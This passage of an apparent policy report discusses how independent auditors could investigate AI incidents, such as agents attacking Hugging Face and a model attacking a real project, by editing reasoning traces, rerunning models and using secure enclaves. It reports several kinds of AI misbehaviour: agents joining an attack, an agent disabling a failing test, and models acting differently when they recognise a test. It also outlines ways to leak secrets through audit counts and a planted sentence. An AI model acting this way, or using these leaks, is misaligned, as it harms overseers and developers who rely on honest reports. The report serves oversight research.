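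The other 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators could query, including without some of its safeguards. They used it to analyse the transcripts, using about $400,000 in free credits. They don't describe rerunning an agent's decision or editing a trace, but they mention further analyses without describing them, so they may have tried something similar.

With OpenAI's permission, the investigators could have taken a history that ended just before a Sol agent joined the attack, changed the evidence that its task was impossible, and counted how many reruns still joined. Each rerun could have stopped as soon as the model output its next action, before any software carried it out. The credits would have covered many such reruns. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2, 2,000 reruns, each with 200,000 tokens of history and 5,000 tokens of new text, would cost about $3,600, less than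 1% of what the investigators spent.

#### What the transcripts could not settle

Without such experiments, the explanation of the agents' motives rests mostly on what they wrote. The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the program they thought would grade them, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. Even correct labels would show only what the agents were thinking about when they joined, not how many would have joined without those thoughts.

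One researcher suggested another explanation. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they might have treated requests on the message board as instructions. Testing this was outside the agreed scope. An auditor who could rerun the model could remove only the requests from the board, then only the information, and compare how many agents joined each time.

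The seventh question, about the test's contribution, was also causal. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to attack in the required way, and Wijk and colleagues think this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. That is plausible, but most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, and the sample omits most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. A random sample of all the agents would have shown whether those with impossible tasks misbehaved more often, even without reruns.

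The amount of material also made the investigators depend on OpenAI's technology. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators did not notice the agents lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

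### AISI's replay of its own incident

AISI was able to rerun the model involved in an incident during its own testing. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test that gave the model internet access and no cyber safeguards. AISI says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it describes replaying the scenario with different information.

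In one version, AISI told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. Unless the model disbelieved what it was told, this suggests that the attacks can't be innocently explained by the model thinking the target was part of an exercise.

The experiment changed the context but not the trace, so it tests the effect of a piece of information without identifying which parts of the model's reasoning mattered. In AISI's results, for example, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often included remarks that they were being tested. The models may have become better behaved or only better at recognising tests. An auditor could begin to separate these explanations by removing the remarks about testing and rerunning the models,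 as Apollo and OpenAI apparently did.

AISI had two advantages that the Hugging Face investigators lacked: it could recreate the test because it had built it, and the model was still available. The Hugging Face incident would also be much harder to reproduce as a whole, because about 1,200 agents used the message board over several days and each agent's context included messages from others. An auditor could still rerun one agent's decision from its recorded history.

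However, AISI was investigating a failure in its own test, so it was less independent of the events than METR and Redwood were of the OpenAI incident. Anthropic published a separate assessment, in which it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but Anthropic had made the model. Neither incident had an investigator with both AISI's ability to rerun the model and METR's independence from the events.

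### Disputes over independence

METR needs developers' goodwill to keep its access. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the four-company pilot wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR itself had supplied much of the evidence for this criticism. It had left out some unflattering claims that it didn't consider solidly defensible or particularly relevant, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

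Wijk and colleagues make a similar admission about the Hugging Face investigation. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They say that they stand by their conclusions, and that developers who volunteer important information should not suffer for it. This is a reasonable defence of an early, voluntary investigation, but readers cannot judge how much milder the report became.

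Money is a weaker objection, because METR takes no payment from developers for this work. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. It accepts free access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew the tokens, METR could buy its own, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model. METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the developers' involvement, which avoids this dependence but does not show what happens inside a company.

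Other critics object to the missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted the redactions in METR's Anthropic assessment, and Brinsa complained that the public had received a verdict without the evidence. Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't examine. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so in Cotra's view it is too early to focus on auditing and verification.

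Anthropic answers that some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, and that evaluators can examine it on the public's behalf. Such review works best when experts would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A different evaluator might therefore have reached a different verdict, which supports Cotra's position.

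Experimental results may be easier to publish than the traces behind them. The investigators' private report on the Hugging Face incident quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. An auditor could instead report, for example, that removing a sentence from a trace lowered the rate at which the model disabled tests from 40% to 10%. That result would be of almost no use to someone trying to distill the model. Agreements would still need to protect such results from redaction, since OpenAI also redacted some of the investigators' numbers.

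Developers have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Working on the developer's premises reduces this risk but makes the work harder to check. After leaving OpenAI's premises, Wijk and colleagues could no longer check some details against the transcripts and had to rely on OpenAI to send them their own partly written draft.

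METR has also disputed the role that others assign to it, saying in an earlier statement that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Developers have since made broader promises. Before announcing METR's employee-like access, Anthropic signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company can keep that pledge by choosing an evaluator that has no power to demand a rerun or publish the evidence.

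## Structured access: proposals and legal powers

Most of these evaluators worked through interfaces that the developer controlled. This arrangement, called structured access, gives chosen outsiders defined powers over a model without giving them the model itself. Shevlane introduced the idea in 2022. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, applied it to outside safety researchers, who would get the minimum access their work requires. They studied which kinds of access published research had relied on and interviewed researchers about their needs. They found that insufficient access often limited the research, but that the access required varied greatly between fields. In 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* added that an interface can offer some white-box tools while the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training,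 stay on the developer's servers.

Structured access gives a developer a way to tell auditors from attackers, because the developer can check which account sent an altered trace.

### Where the taxonomies place traces

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, for evaluating dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Each level combines powers over the model with information about it and time to test it.

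| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, raw traces, versions from different stages of training or without safety training, safety filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Viewing and changing internal states, custom training objectives, full access to the filters |
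| Information | Standing instructions, outline of the training data, safeguards and their performance | Detailed evaluation methods, settings used when the model runs | Contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |

Token probabilities would let an auditor who runs interventions estimate a model's tendencies from fewer reruns. Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly offer AL2 today. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The evaluators who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which is less time than even AL1 allows.

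The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, used the same three levels to study the security risks of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and expert consultations, which involved 39 people in all, some of them from AI developers. Google supported the project. The study did not cover access by government regulators.

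The two papers classify raw traces differently. Charnock and colleagues include them in AL1, but Hurel and colleagues place them in AL2 and give AL1 evaluators only final answers and refusals. A contract for "AL1 access" could therefore give an auditor every raw trace or none, depending on which paper's definition applied.

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. A high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, a medium rating that the access meaningfully helps, and a low rating that its contribution is indirect or limited. These are their ratings for three of the types:

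| Risk | Querying the model, including reading traces | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model, including by distillation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding its abilities from knowledge of how it was made | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Lasting manipulation of the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Bypassing its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
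| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the evaluation | Medium | Not applicable | High |

Like Charnock and colleagues, Hurel and colleagues have no entry for editing a trace. Their "write" access category covers changes to a model's weights (its parameters), internal states and safety controls. A developer who put trace editing in that category because of the name would overstate its danger. The paper distinguishes a jailbreak, which tricks an unchanged model until the session ends, from manipulation, which alters the model for every later user. Like a jailbreak, an edited trace leaves the model unchanged. Its risks resemble those in the first column. Forged reasoning might lead the model to bypass its safeguards, and an auditor has to read the trace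 to choose which sentences to edit, so the trace could leak.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and most of their examples don't involve third-party evaluations. In one of the examples closest to such an evaluation, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta had handed over the model itself, which structured access is meant to avoid.

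### What auditors have asked for

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, starts with the problem that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. An evaluator who reads traces can detect this recognition only when the model mentions it. Anthropic used probes, small programs that detect a concept in a model's internal states, to look for unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. It found such awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words.

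Apollo also confirms that its 2025 study with OpenAI involved directly editing the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Removal therefore had nearly twice the effect of insertion. This may be because the inserted remarks fitted the surrounding reasoning less well, as Macar and colleagues found with handwritten sentences.

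Apollo Research points out that standard black-box access doesn't allow this experiment. In its closing list of demands, it asks for raw traces, further training, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and the internal states that a model produces as it writes, but not for the power to edit traces. It also wants developers to share any steering they use in their own tests. Steering means strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal states while it runs, for example to make it less aware that it is being tested.

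Apollo's last demand is that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever a developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well. This would cover trace editing at a company whose staff edit traces in their own evaluations, but a company that had never tried it would not have to let outsiders do it.

White-box access would help auditors test whether beliefs an agent hasn't written down affect its behavior, a question that trace editing leaves open. In the billing case, the agent might believe that the test is unreliable without writing it down. If the auditor could find and suppress the internal pattern that corresponds to this belief, a fall in the rate of disabled tests would suggest that the belief mattered, regardless of what was in the trace. It is difficult to find the right pattern and change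 nothing else, so the auditor would also need to suppress unrelated patterns as a control. Apollo carries out evaluations of this kind and would benefit from wider access, but its edited traces are good evidence that reading traces alone can miss something important.

METR's demands concern incidents that have already happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access that METR thinks investigators need:

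- to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- to search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like developers to remove parts of the training data and see how the resulting model behaves. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

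The second item matters because a transcript records only what the billing agent read and wrote. A rerun that continues past the agent's next action also needs the company's files as they stood at the point where the rerun starts. Without them, the agent's next command would fail or return something different, and the auditor would no longer be studying the original situation.

*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* lists experiments that other researchers would run if they had unrestricted access to OpenAI. The first is to tell the model that OpenAI's researchers will closely monitor its progress. If it then misbehaves less, it probably knew that they would object. Another is to train the model on invented documents about a new law, under which hacking an outside company could lead to the model's deletion, and then test whether it still attacks. Such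 training can plant a belief without inserting an odd sentence into the trace, where the model could ignore or overwrite it. But it also changes the model, so the results come from a slightly different model than the one involved in the incident.

Trace editing is missing from METR's list, as The Decoder reports it, and from these leading experiments. One likely reason is that many evaluators want to know what a model can do or how often it misbehaves, and they can measure both by running the model. They need to edit traces only to find out why it acted as it did.

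### Security objections

Deeper access creates more ways for secrets to leak. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's internal design, and that a list of successful attacks on its safety filters would be useful to criminals. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another. Supervising visitors also takes staff time.

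Most of their remedies come from other industries. Auditors can use temporary accounts that expire automatically and give access only to what their task requires. Developers can log which files auditors open, have them sign non-disclosure agreements, and let them read the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Hurel and colleagues add hardware security keys, personnel vetting, reviews of query patterns, and environments from which nobody can export data. They make developers responsible for the technical measures, and developers and auditors jointly responsible for the contractual ones.

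Some of these measures would obstruct interventions. In a review of query patterns, reruns could look like distillation. Hurel and colleagues suggest a strict ban on "distillation-style" logging during evaluations, but an auditor has to record reruns in order to count them. They also suggest requiring data to be destroyed, which could stop a second investigator from checking the first one's results. An agreement on interventions would need exceptions for approved experiments, and someone other than the auditor would have to keep the data afterwards.

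Access also stays narrow for reasons other than security. One evaluator quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) attributed short testing windows and limited API access to evaluators' need to stay on developers' "good side". Better safeguards would remove a developer's best argument for refusing access, but they wouldn't give auditors any way to compel it.

### An interface for interventions

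None of these proposals describes an interface for the experiments the billing auditor needs. The design below is this report's own analysis, based on those experiments and the published security advice.

| Operation | Use in the billing case | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Fork a conversation | Copy the run up to a point just before the agent disabled the test | The original record can't change |
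| Edit the copy | Replace "This test is unreliable" with a paraphrase or its opposite | The server marks every edit |
| Change the context but keep the reasoning | Add the log of test failures and restore the agent's old reasoning | The server suspends the prefix check only inside the copy |
| Resample from a chosen point | Generate 1,000 continuations after each version of the sentence | The model version and settings stay fixed |
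| Log the experiment | Record every edit and every rerun, including unsuccessful ones | Neither side can delete entries |

Forking would work even if the developer had kept no copy of the trace, because the company still has the sealed blocks and the developer has the key. With the company's consent, the auditor would upload the conversation, and the server would open the blocks and place the reasoning in a separate branch. The company would supply a matching copy of its code.

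Within the branch, the server would label each passage as written by the model, the customer or the auditor. The model shouldn't see these labels, because a label marking a sentence as the auditor's could change what the model does next. The server should also seal edited branches with a key that the ordinary service doesn't accept. Otherwise, somebody could use forged reasoning from an audit to steer a model that customers rely on.

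Auditors must be able to resample a trace from any sentence they choose, and to search the continuations for a deleted idea so they can measure how often it returns. The developer would have to keep the relevant model available after releasing its successor. Charnock and colleagues recommend such stable access so that others can repeat evaluations, and incident investigators need it even more.

In the earlier examples, screening a 50-sentence trace takes 5,000 reruns. Confirming the effect of one suspect sentence might take another 3,000, with 1,000 each for the original, a replacement and a harmless paraphrase. At an estimated $0.60 per rerun, all 8,000 would cost about $4,800. If the interface allowed 200 reruns a day, an auditor would need 40 days to finish. To finish within the 20 business days of AL1, the auditor would need at least 400 a day.

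The log would show whether an auditor had tried twenty edits and reported only the one that worked, and it would show the developer how the auditor had used the access. But a developer who watched the log live would learn which explanation the auditor suspected, and could prepare a defence or cut the investigation short. One compromise is to show the developer the volume of activity and automated security alerts during the audit, and the edits only after the auditor has submitted the findings. Agents must not have access to the log. In a post on AI systems that cover up misbehaviour, METR argues for treating the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure.

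### Theft, leaks and substitution

The interface would distinguish auditors from attackers by their credentials, so a thief with an auditor's key would look like an auditor. METR (2026) has explained how attackers stole its API key. In March, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check and exposed the server to the internet for several days. The attackers asked an agent for the key, and the agent revealed it. Over three weeks, they used credits worth about $600,000.

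METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large evaluations and was used to strange error messages. The developer had provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill, and keys of that kind had no spending limit. If the key had given access to an interface for editing traces, rather than to public models, the attacker could have spent three weeks collecting raw reasoning and testing forged reasoning against the model's safeguards.

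A spending limit of $9,600, twice the expected cost of the billing audit, would have cut the attacker off after less than 2% of the amount stolen from METR. The developer should set such a limit for each experiment, since the auditor's own monitoring may fail. A hardware security key would make the credential harder to copy.

Restricting the key to one transcript would give only limited protection, because an auditor who may change the context can add a new request, and a thief with the key could do the same. The thief could use the billing conversation, for example, to ask for reasoning about an unrelated subject. The developer could require auditors to register changes to the context in advance and run only those, but this would slow them down in following up unexpected results.

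Traces can also leak from the auditor's own storage. METR treats hidden reasoning as sensitive and keeps it behind internal barriers, apart from ordinary data. In May, however, it accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to hold only non-sensitive results, but somebody had mistakenly put some sensitive model data there, and a bug made that data accessible. An independent security researcher reported the bug. Attackers had also probed the system, apparently without finding it.

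Traces are safest when they never leave the developer's servers. The auditor has to read the original trace to choose an edit, but usually needs only a count from the thousands of reruns. They could write a program that runs on those servers and returns the number of runs that disabled the test. They might then read 200 of the 8,000 continuations in full to check that the program was classifying them correctly, and the rest would stay on the servers.

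Even if all 8,000 leaked, they would be of limited use to a distiller. The distillation campaigns Anthropic described involved about 2,000 times as many exchanges, and the audit's reruns would all be of the same failing test. Private data in the company's files may be a more serious concern.

Substitution is harder to prevent. The developer could connect the auditor to a better-behaved model, or to the right model with an extra hidden instruction. This could also happen by accident, for example after an update that fixed the fault under investigation. The auditor can compare the interface with the public service by sending the same unedited history to both. If the agent disabled the test in about 40% of 1,000 runs on each, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 4 percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to reveal a model that behaves clearly differently.

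A dishonest developer could pass this check by using the real model for unedited requests and another for edited ones. The public service rejects edited traces, so the auditor would have nothing to compare the second model with. The auditor could partly address this by changing the test results, which the public service allows after the first reasoning block. The comparison is impossible for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

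Auditors can also use token probabilities to test whether the model behind the interface wrote the original trace. If it did, it should assign that text roughly the same probability as its own new continuations from the same point. A much lower probability would suggest a different model or different settings. But the developer also supplies these probabilities, so the test is better at catching mistakes than fraud. Under structured access, auditors must therefore trust the developer about which model is running, unless hardware can provide independent evidence.

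### What European law provides

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, such as loss of human control. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how to meet this duty. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these three standards as matching AL1, AL2 and AL3, but the Code doesn't define the access each one requires.

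Charnock and colleagues read Measure 3.5 of the Code as requiring signatories to give outside evaluators the chains of thought of the model version with the fewest safeguards, so that the evaluators can monitor the model after its release. They infer that evaluators should probably get the same access before release. Appendix 3.4 covers chains of thought and internal states. Apollo describes it as a provision for developers' in-house evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues also apply parts of the appendix to outside evaluators. If Apollo is right, outside evaluators have a much weaker claim to white-box access. Apollo wants the EU to issue guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access.

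Neither account of the Code mentions a right to alter a trace and rerun the model. An evaluator could argue that "appropriate" access includes editing the trace whenever the question is causal, as it was in the study of o3. But the Code concerns systemic risks, so the company whose billing agent disabled a test would struggle to use it to get an audit of one faulty repair.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other appropriate technical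 means, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The article doesn't mention reasoning traces, but "appropriate technical means" could plausibly include an interface for editing them. This is probably the best existing legal route to intervening on a closed model. Only the Commission can use it, so an independent auditor would need to be appointed by the Commission.

### Proposals in the United States

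No U.S. federal law gives auditors comparable access. State legislatures have tried several approaches. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, as of June 2026, only the more modest ones had become law, and these mirror what the industry already does.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Its stated purpose covers the development of frontier AI as well as its deployment (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*). Covering development could matter for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which mostly involved an unreleased model. The bill grew out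 of a longer draft, which the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes as relying on disclosure and independent verification instead of government approval before release.

MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), relaying a report by Punchbowl News, describes a Senate draft from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The reported terms would create a legal duty to manage cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, require prompt alerts to the Commerce Department about major jumps in capability, let the government ask courts to block models that don't comply, and override state laws. They do not include access for independent auditors.

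Congress had three major proposals before it by 4 December, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They were a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. These accounts of the American proposals describe audits and evaluations in general terms and don't mention raw traces or interventions.

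Meanwhile, members of Congress have asked for records. In answering an earlier letter about its July incidents, OpenAI pointed Representative Casar to the investigation by METR and Redwood, among other material. Casar then complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested. A company can thus cite a voluntary investigation as a reason not to give records to anyone else.

In September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether METR and Redwood had received unrestricted access to the agents' prompt and orchestration logs for the whole incident. Orchestration logs record how software starts agents and passes work between them. Blumenthal cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had limited the investigators to one week of data, and argued for mandatory independent audits under his bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. He didn't ask whether the investigators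 could rerun the agents' decisions.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, and suggested making it compulsory for serious incidents. To allow interventions, such a law would have to give investigators the right to run the model with altered copies of its traces, and require the developer to preserve the model and the original traces. Placing evaluators inside the company would not be enough, because Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises and still could not query the main model involved.

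## Running audits inside secure enclaves

An auditor with legal access to the developer's building would still have to trust the developer about which model was running, and the developer would have to trust the auditor not to leak its traces. A secure enclave reduces the need for both kinds of trust. It is a hardware-protected computing environment that shields a program and its data from whoever operates the machine.

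### How an enclave works

Normally, the operator of a computer can read everything in its memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* how an enclave prevents this. When the enclave starts, the processor generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. No software can read this key, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops, so an operator who copied the memory would get only encrypted data. Recent Nvidia chips extend this protection to graphics processors (GPUs), which large models need.

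An outsider can't tell from encryption alone what the enclave does with the data, so remote attestation provides signed evidence of which program is running. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware to the application, the layer before it calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The processor signs these hashes with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

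The signed report also contains a random number chosen by the person who requested it, which shows that the report isn't a copy of an old one. It also includes a public key that the enclave has just generated. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this key to control who can read the data. Each party compares the hashes in the report with those of the program it approved, and sends its data only if they match. The party encrypts the data and sends it with a decryption key that only this enclave can recover.

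The comparison is only useful if the parties know which program produces a given hash. If the source code is public and always builds into exactly the same program, anyone can rebuild it and calculate the expected hash.

### Auditing the disabled test

The audit below is hypothetical, but most of its steps come from existing prototypes.

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that edits a trace, resamples from the edited point and counts how many continuations disable the test. The auditor tries it out on an open-weight model such as gpt-oss. Both sides then inspect the final source code and calculate its hash.
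2. A cloud company starts an enclave with this program. Each side asks for an attestation report and checks it.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model and the raw trace. The auditor sends the encrypted edits, which include a replacement for "This test is unreliable" and a harmless paraphrase.
4. The enclave, which has no network connection, carries out the 8,000 reruns from the earlier example. Each rerun stops at the agent's next action, so the enclave doesn't need a working copy of the billing software.
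5. The program releases one count for each version of the trace, with a signed statement linking the counts to hashes of the model, the original trace and the edits.
6. The enclave shuts down and erases its memory.

The auditor never sees the model or the raw trace, and the developer doesn't learn which sentence the auditor suspects. The developer also can't switch to a different model for edited requests, as it could under structured access, because the approved program uses the same model for every rerun.

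Whoever hosts the enclave can still switch it off. But a developer hosting it would not see the counts before their release, so it couldn't selectively stop audits that were going badly.

### How much the results can reveal

A count from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most

log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits

of information. A thousand such counts carry at most about 6,660 bits, or 830 bytes. The billing audit would release much less. Screening 50 sentences with 100 reruns each produces 50 counts. Confirming the effect of one sentence produces another three, each from 0 to 1,000 and worth at most 9.97 bits. The total is

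50 × 6.66 + 3 × 9.97 ≈ 363 bits

or about 45 bytes. This limit holds even if the auditor's code is malicious, provided that nothing except the counts leaves the enclave.

Even a few bytes can matter if an attacker chooses them. Thirty-nine counts from 0 to 100 can encode a 256-bit encryption key. The attacker might not need malicious code, because an inserted sentence could tell the agent to disable the test only if the next bit of a password in the company's files is 1. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a similar attack on a system that answers questions about private data, and limits it with a budget. Forty questions with four possible answers each can release at most 80 bits. A developer could set a similar budget for counts, or round them. Rounding a count from 0 to 100 to the nearest five reduces the most it can release to 4.39 bits, but makes small effects harder to detect.

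Running times and error messages can also leak information. Rowstron suggests returning every answer after the same delay. The program should report a failure only as "error", because a detailed message might contain part of the trace.

Trace excerpts reveal far more than counts do. Under structured access, the auditor might read 200 continuations in full. At 5,000 tokens each, that is about 4 megabytes of text, almost 90,000 times the limit for the billing audit's counts. But auditors often need excerpts to form a hypothesis and to check that the program is counting correctly.

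An auditor could look for influential sentences without reading any of them. The program could remove each of the 50 sentences in turn and return the counts. If the outcome changes only when sentence 31 is removed, the auditor could ask the developer to release just that sentence. This method would fail when many sentences each have a small influence, as in Macar and colleagues' experiment with the professor's hint.

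An AI model could also read the trace inside the enclave and answer questions about it. In Rowstron's prototype, an AI inspector explored private code but could reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A second model chose the questions and combined the replies into a verdict. Rowstron tested the prototype on the code for 21 computer science papers. When the second model was working from the wrong paper, it correctly concluded all 21 times that the code did not implement the paper. But 18 of the 63 verdicts on matters such as the code's completeness also changed, although the code was the same.

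Such an inspector might help an auditor find a suspicious passage, but its verdicts would be weak evidence about the cause of an action. Text in the trace could also influence its verdicts, as transcripts influenced the agents that read them for the Hugging Face investigators. Rowstron's prototype didn't test secrecy, because it only emulated an enclave and sent the code to Gemini 3 Pro on outside servers.

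### Pilots and prototypes

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with private data, tested an enclave with staff from AISI and Anthropic in 2024. The partners used public stand-ins for their secrets: GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) and five rows of a biology dataset. They ran the evaluation on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the program and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that.

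Schnabl and colleagues built a fuller system a year later, in which the auditor's code and data also remain secret and only one combined result leaves the enclave. They ran it on Amazon's enclaves without a GPU, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, and the GPU produced 202.

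Schnabl and colleagues estimate that running a model in an enclave costs 21.7 times as much as running it on a GPU. But their own prices, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, imply a ratio of 48, and the 21.7 figure matches their test on ordinary processors without an enclave. Speed would be a bigger problem than cost for the billing audit, because its 8,000 reruns, at 5,000 tokens each, would take one enclave machine about 250 days.

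GPUs with built-in protection remove most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for a company that sells this kind of technology, Confidential.ai, compared a machine with its protection on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters, running on eight GPUs, lost about 3% of its speed when it wrote 2,048 tokens in reply to 1,024 tokens of input, but 14% when it wrote only 256. With badly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40%. With 32,768 tokens of input, the protected machine wrote about 1,160 tokens per second, a speed at which it would finish the billing audit's 40 million tokens in about ten hours.

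*EnclaveX* (2026) reports that its attestation layer caused no slowdown beyond that of the protected machine when running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H200.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one protected H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's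 parameters.

This pilot is the strongest evidence so far that a major developer will put a commercial model in an enclave for outsiders to test. But Trask and colleagues reported no scores and took their slowdown figure of less than 5% from Nvidia. AVERI's staff read and graded the model's responses themselves, so the pilot didn't test grading inside the enclave, which an audit of secret traces would require.

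In both of OpenMined's pilots, agreement between the parties was a bigger obstacle than computing, and Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Standard programs could reduce this work where many organisations need the same kind of test. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on one such system, which tests medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code.

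### Trusting the hardware

An enclave's guarantees depend on the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer helped the operator cheat, or somebody extracted the secrets from a chip, a false program could present a valid signature. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild and check them. Trask and colleagues argue that a targeted attack would still be difficult, because every customer gets the same software.

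In the Gemini pilot, the evaluators had to rely on Google, the company under test, for the model, the cloud, and the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Using a different cloud company and an independent verifier would reduce this dependence, but the developer would then have to send its model to a machine outside its control. Many developers would probably refuse, because the model is worth far more than any trace.

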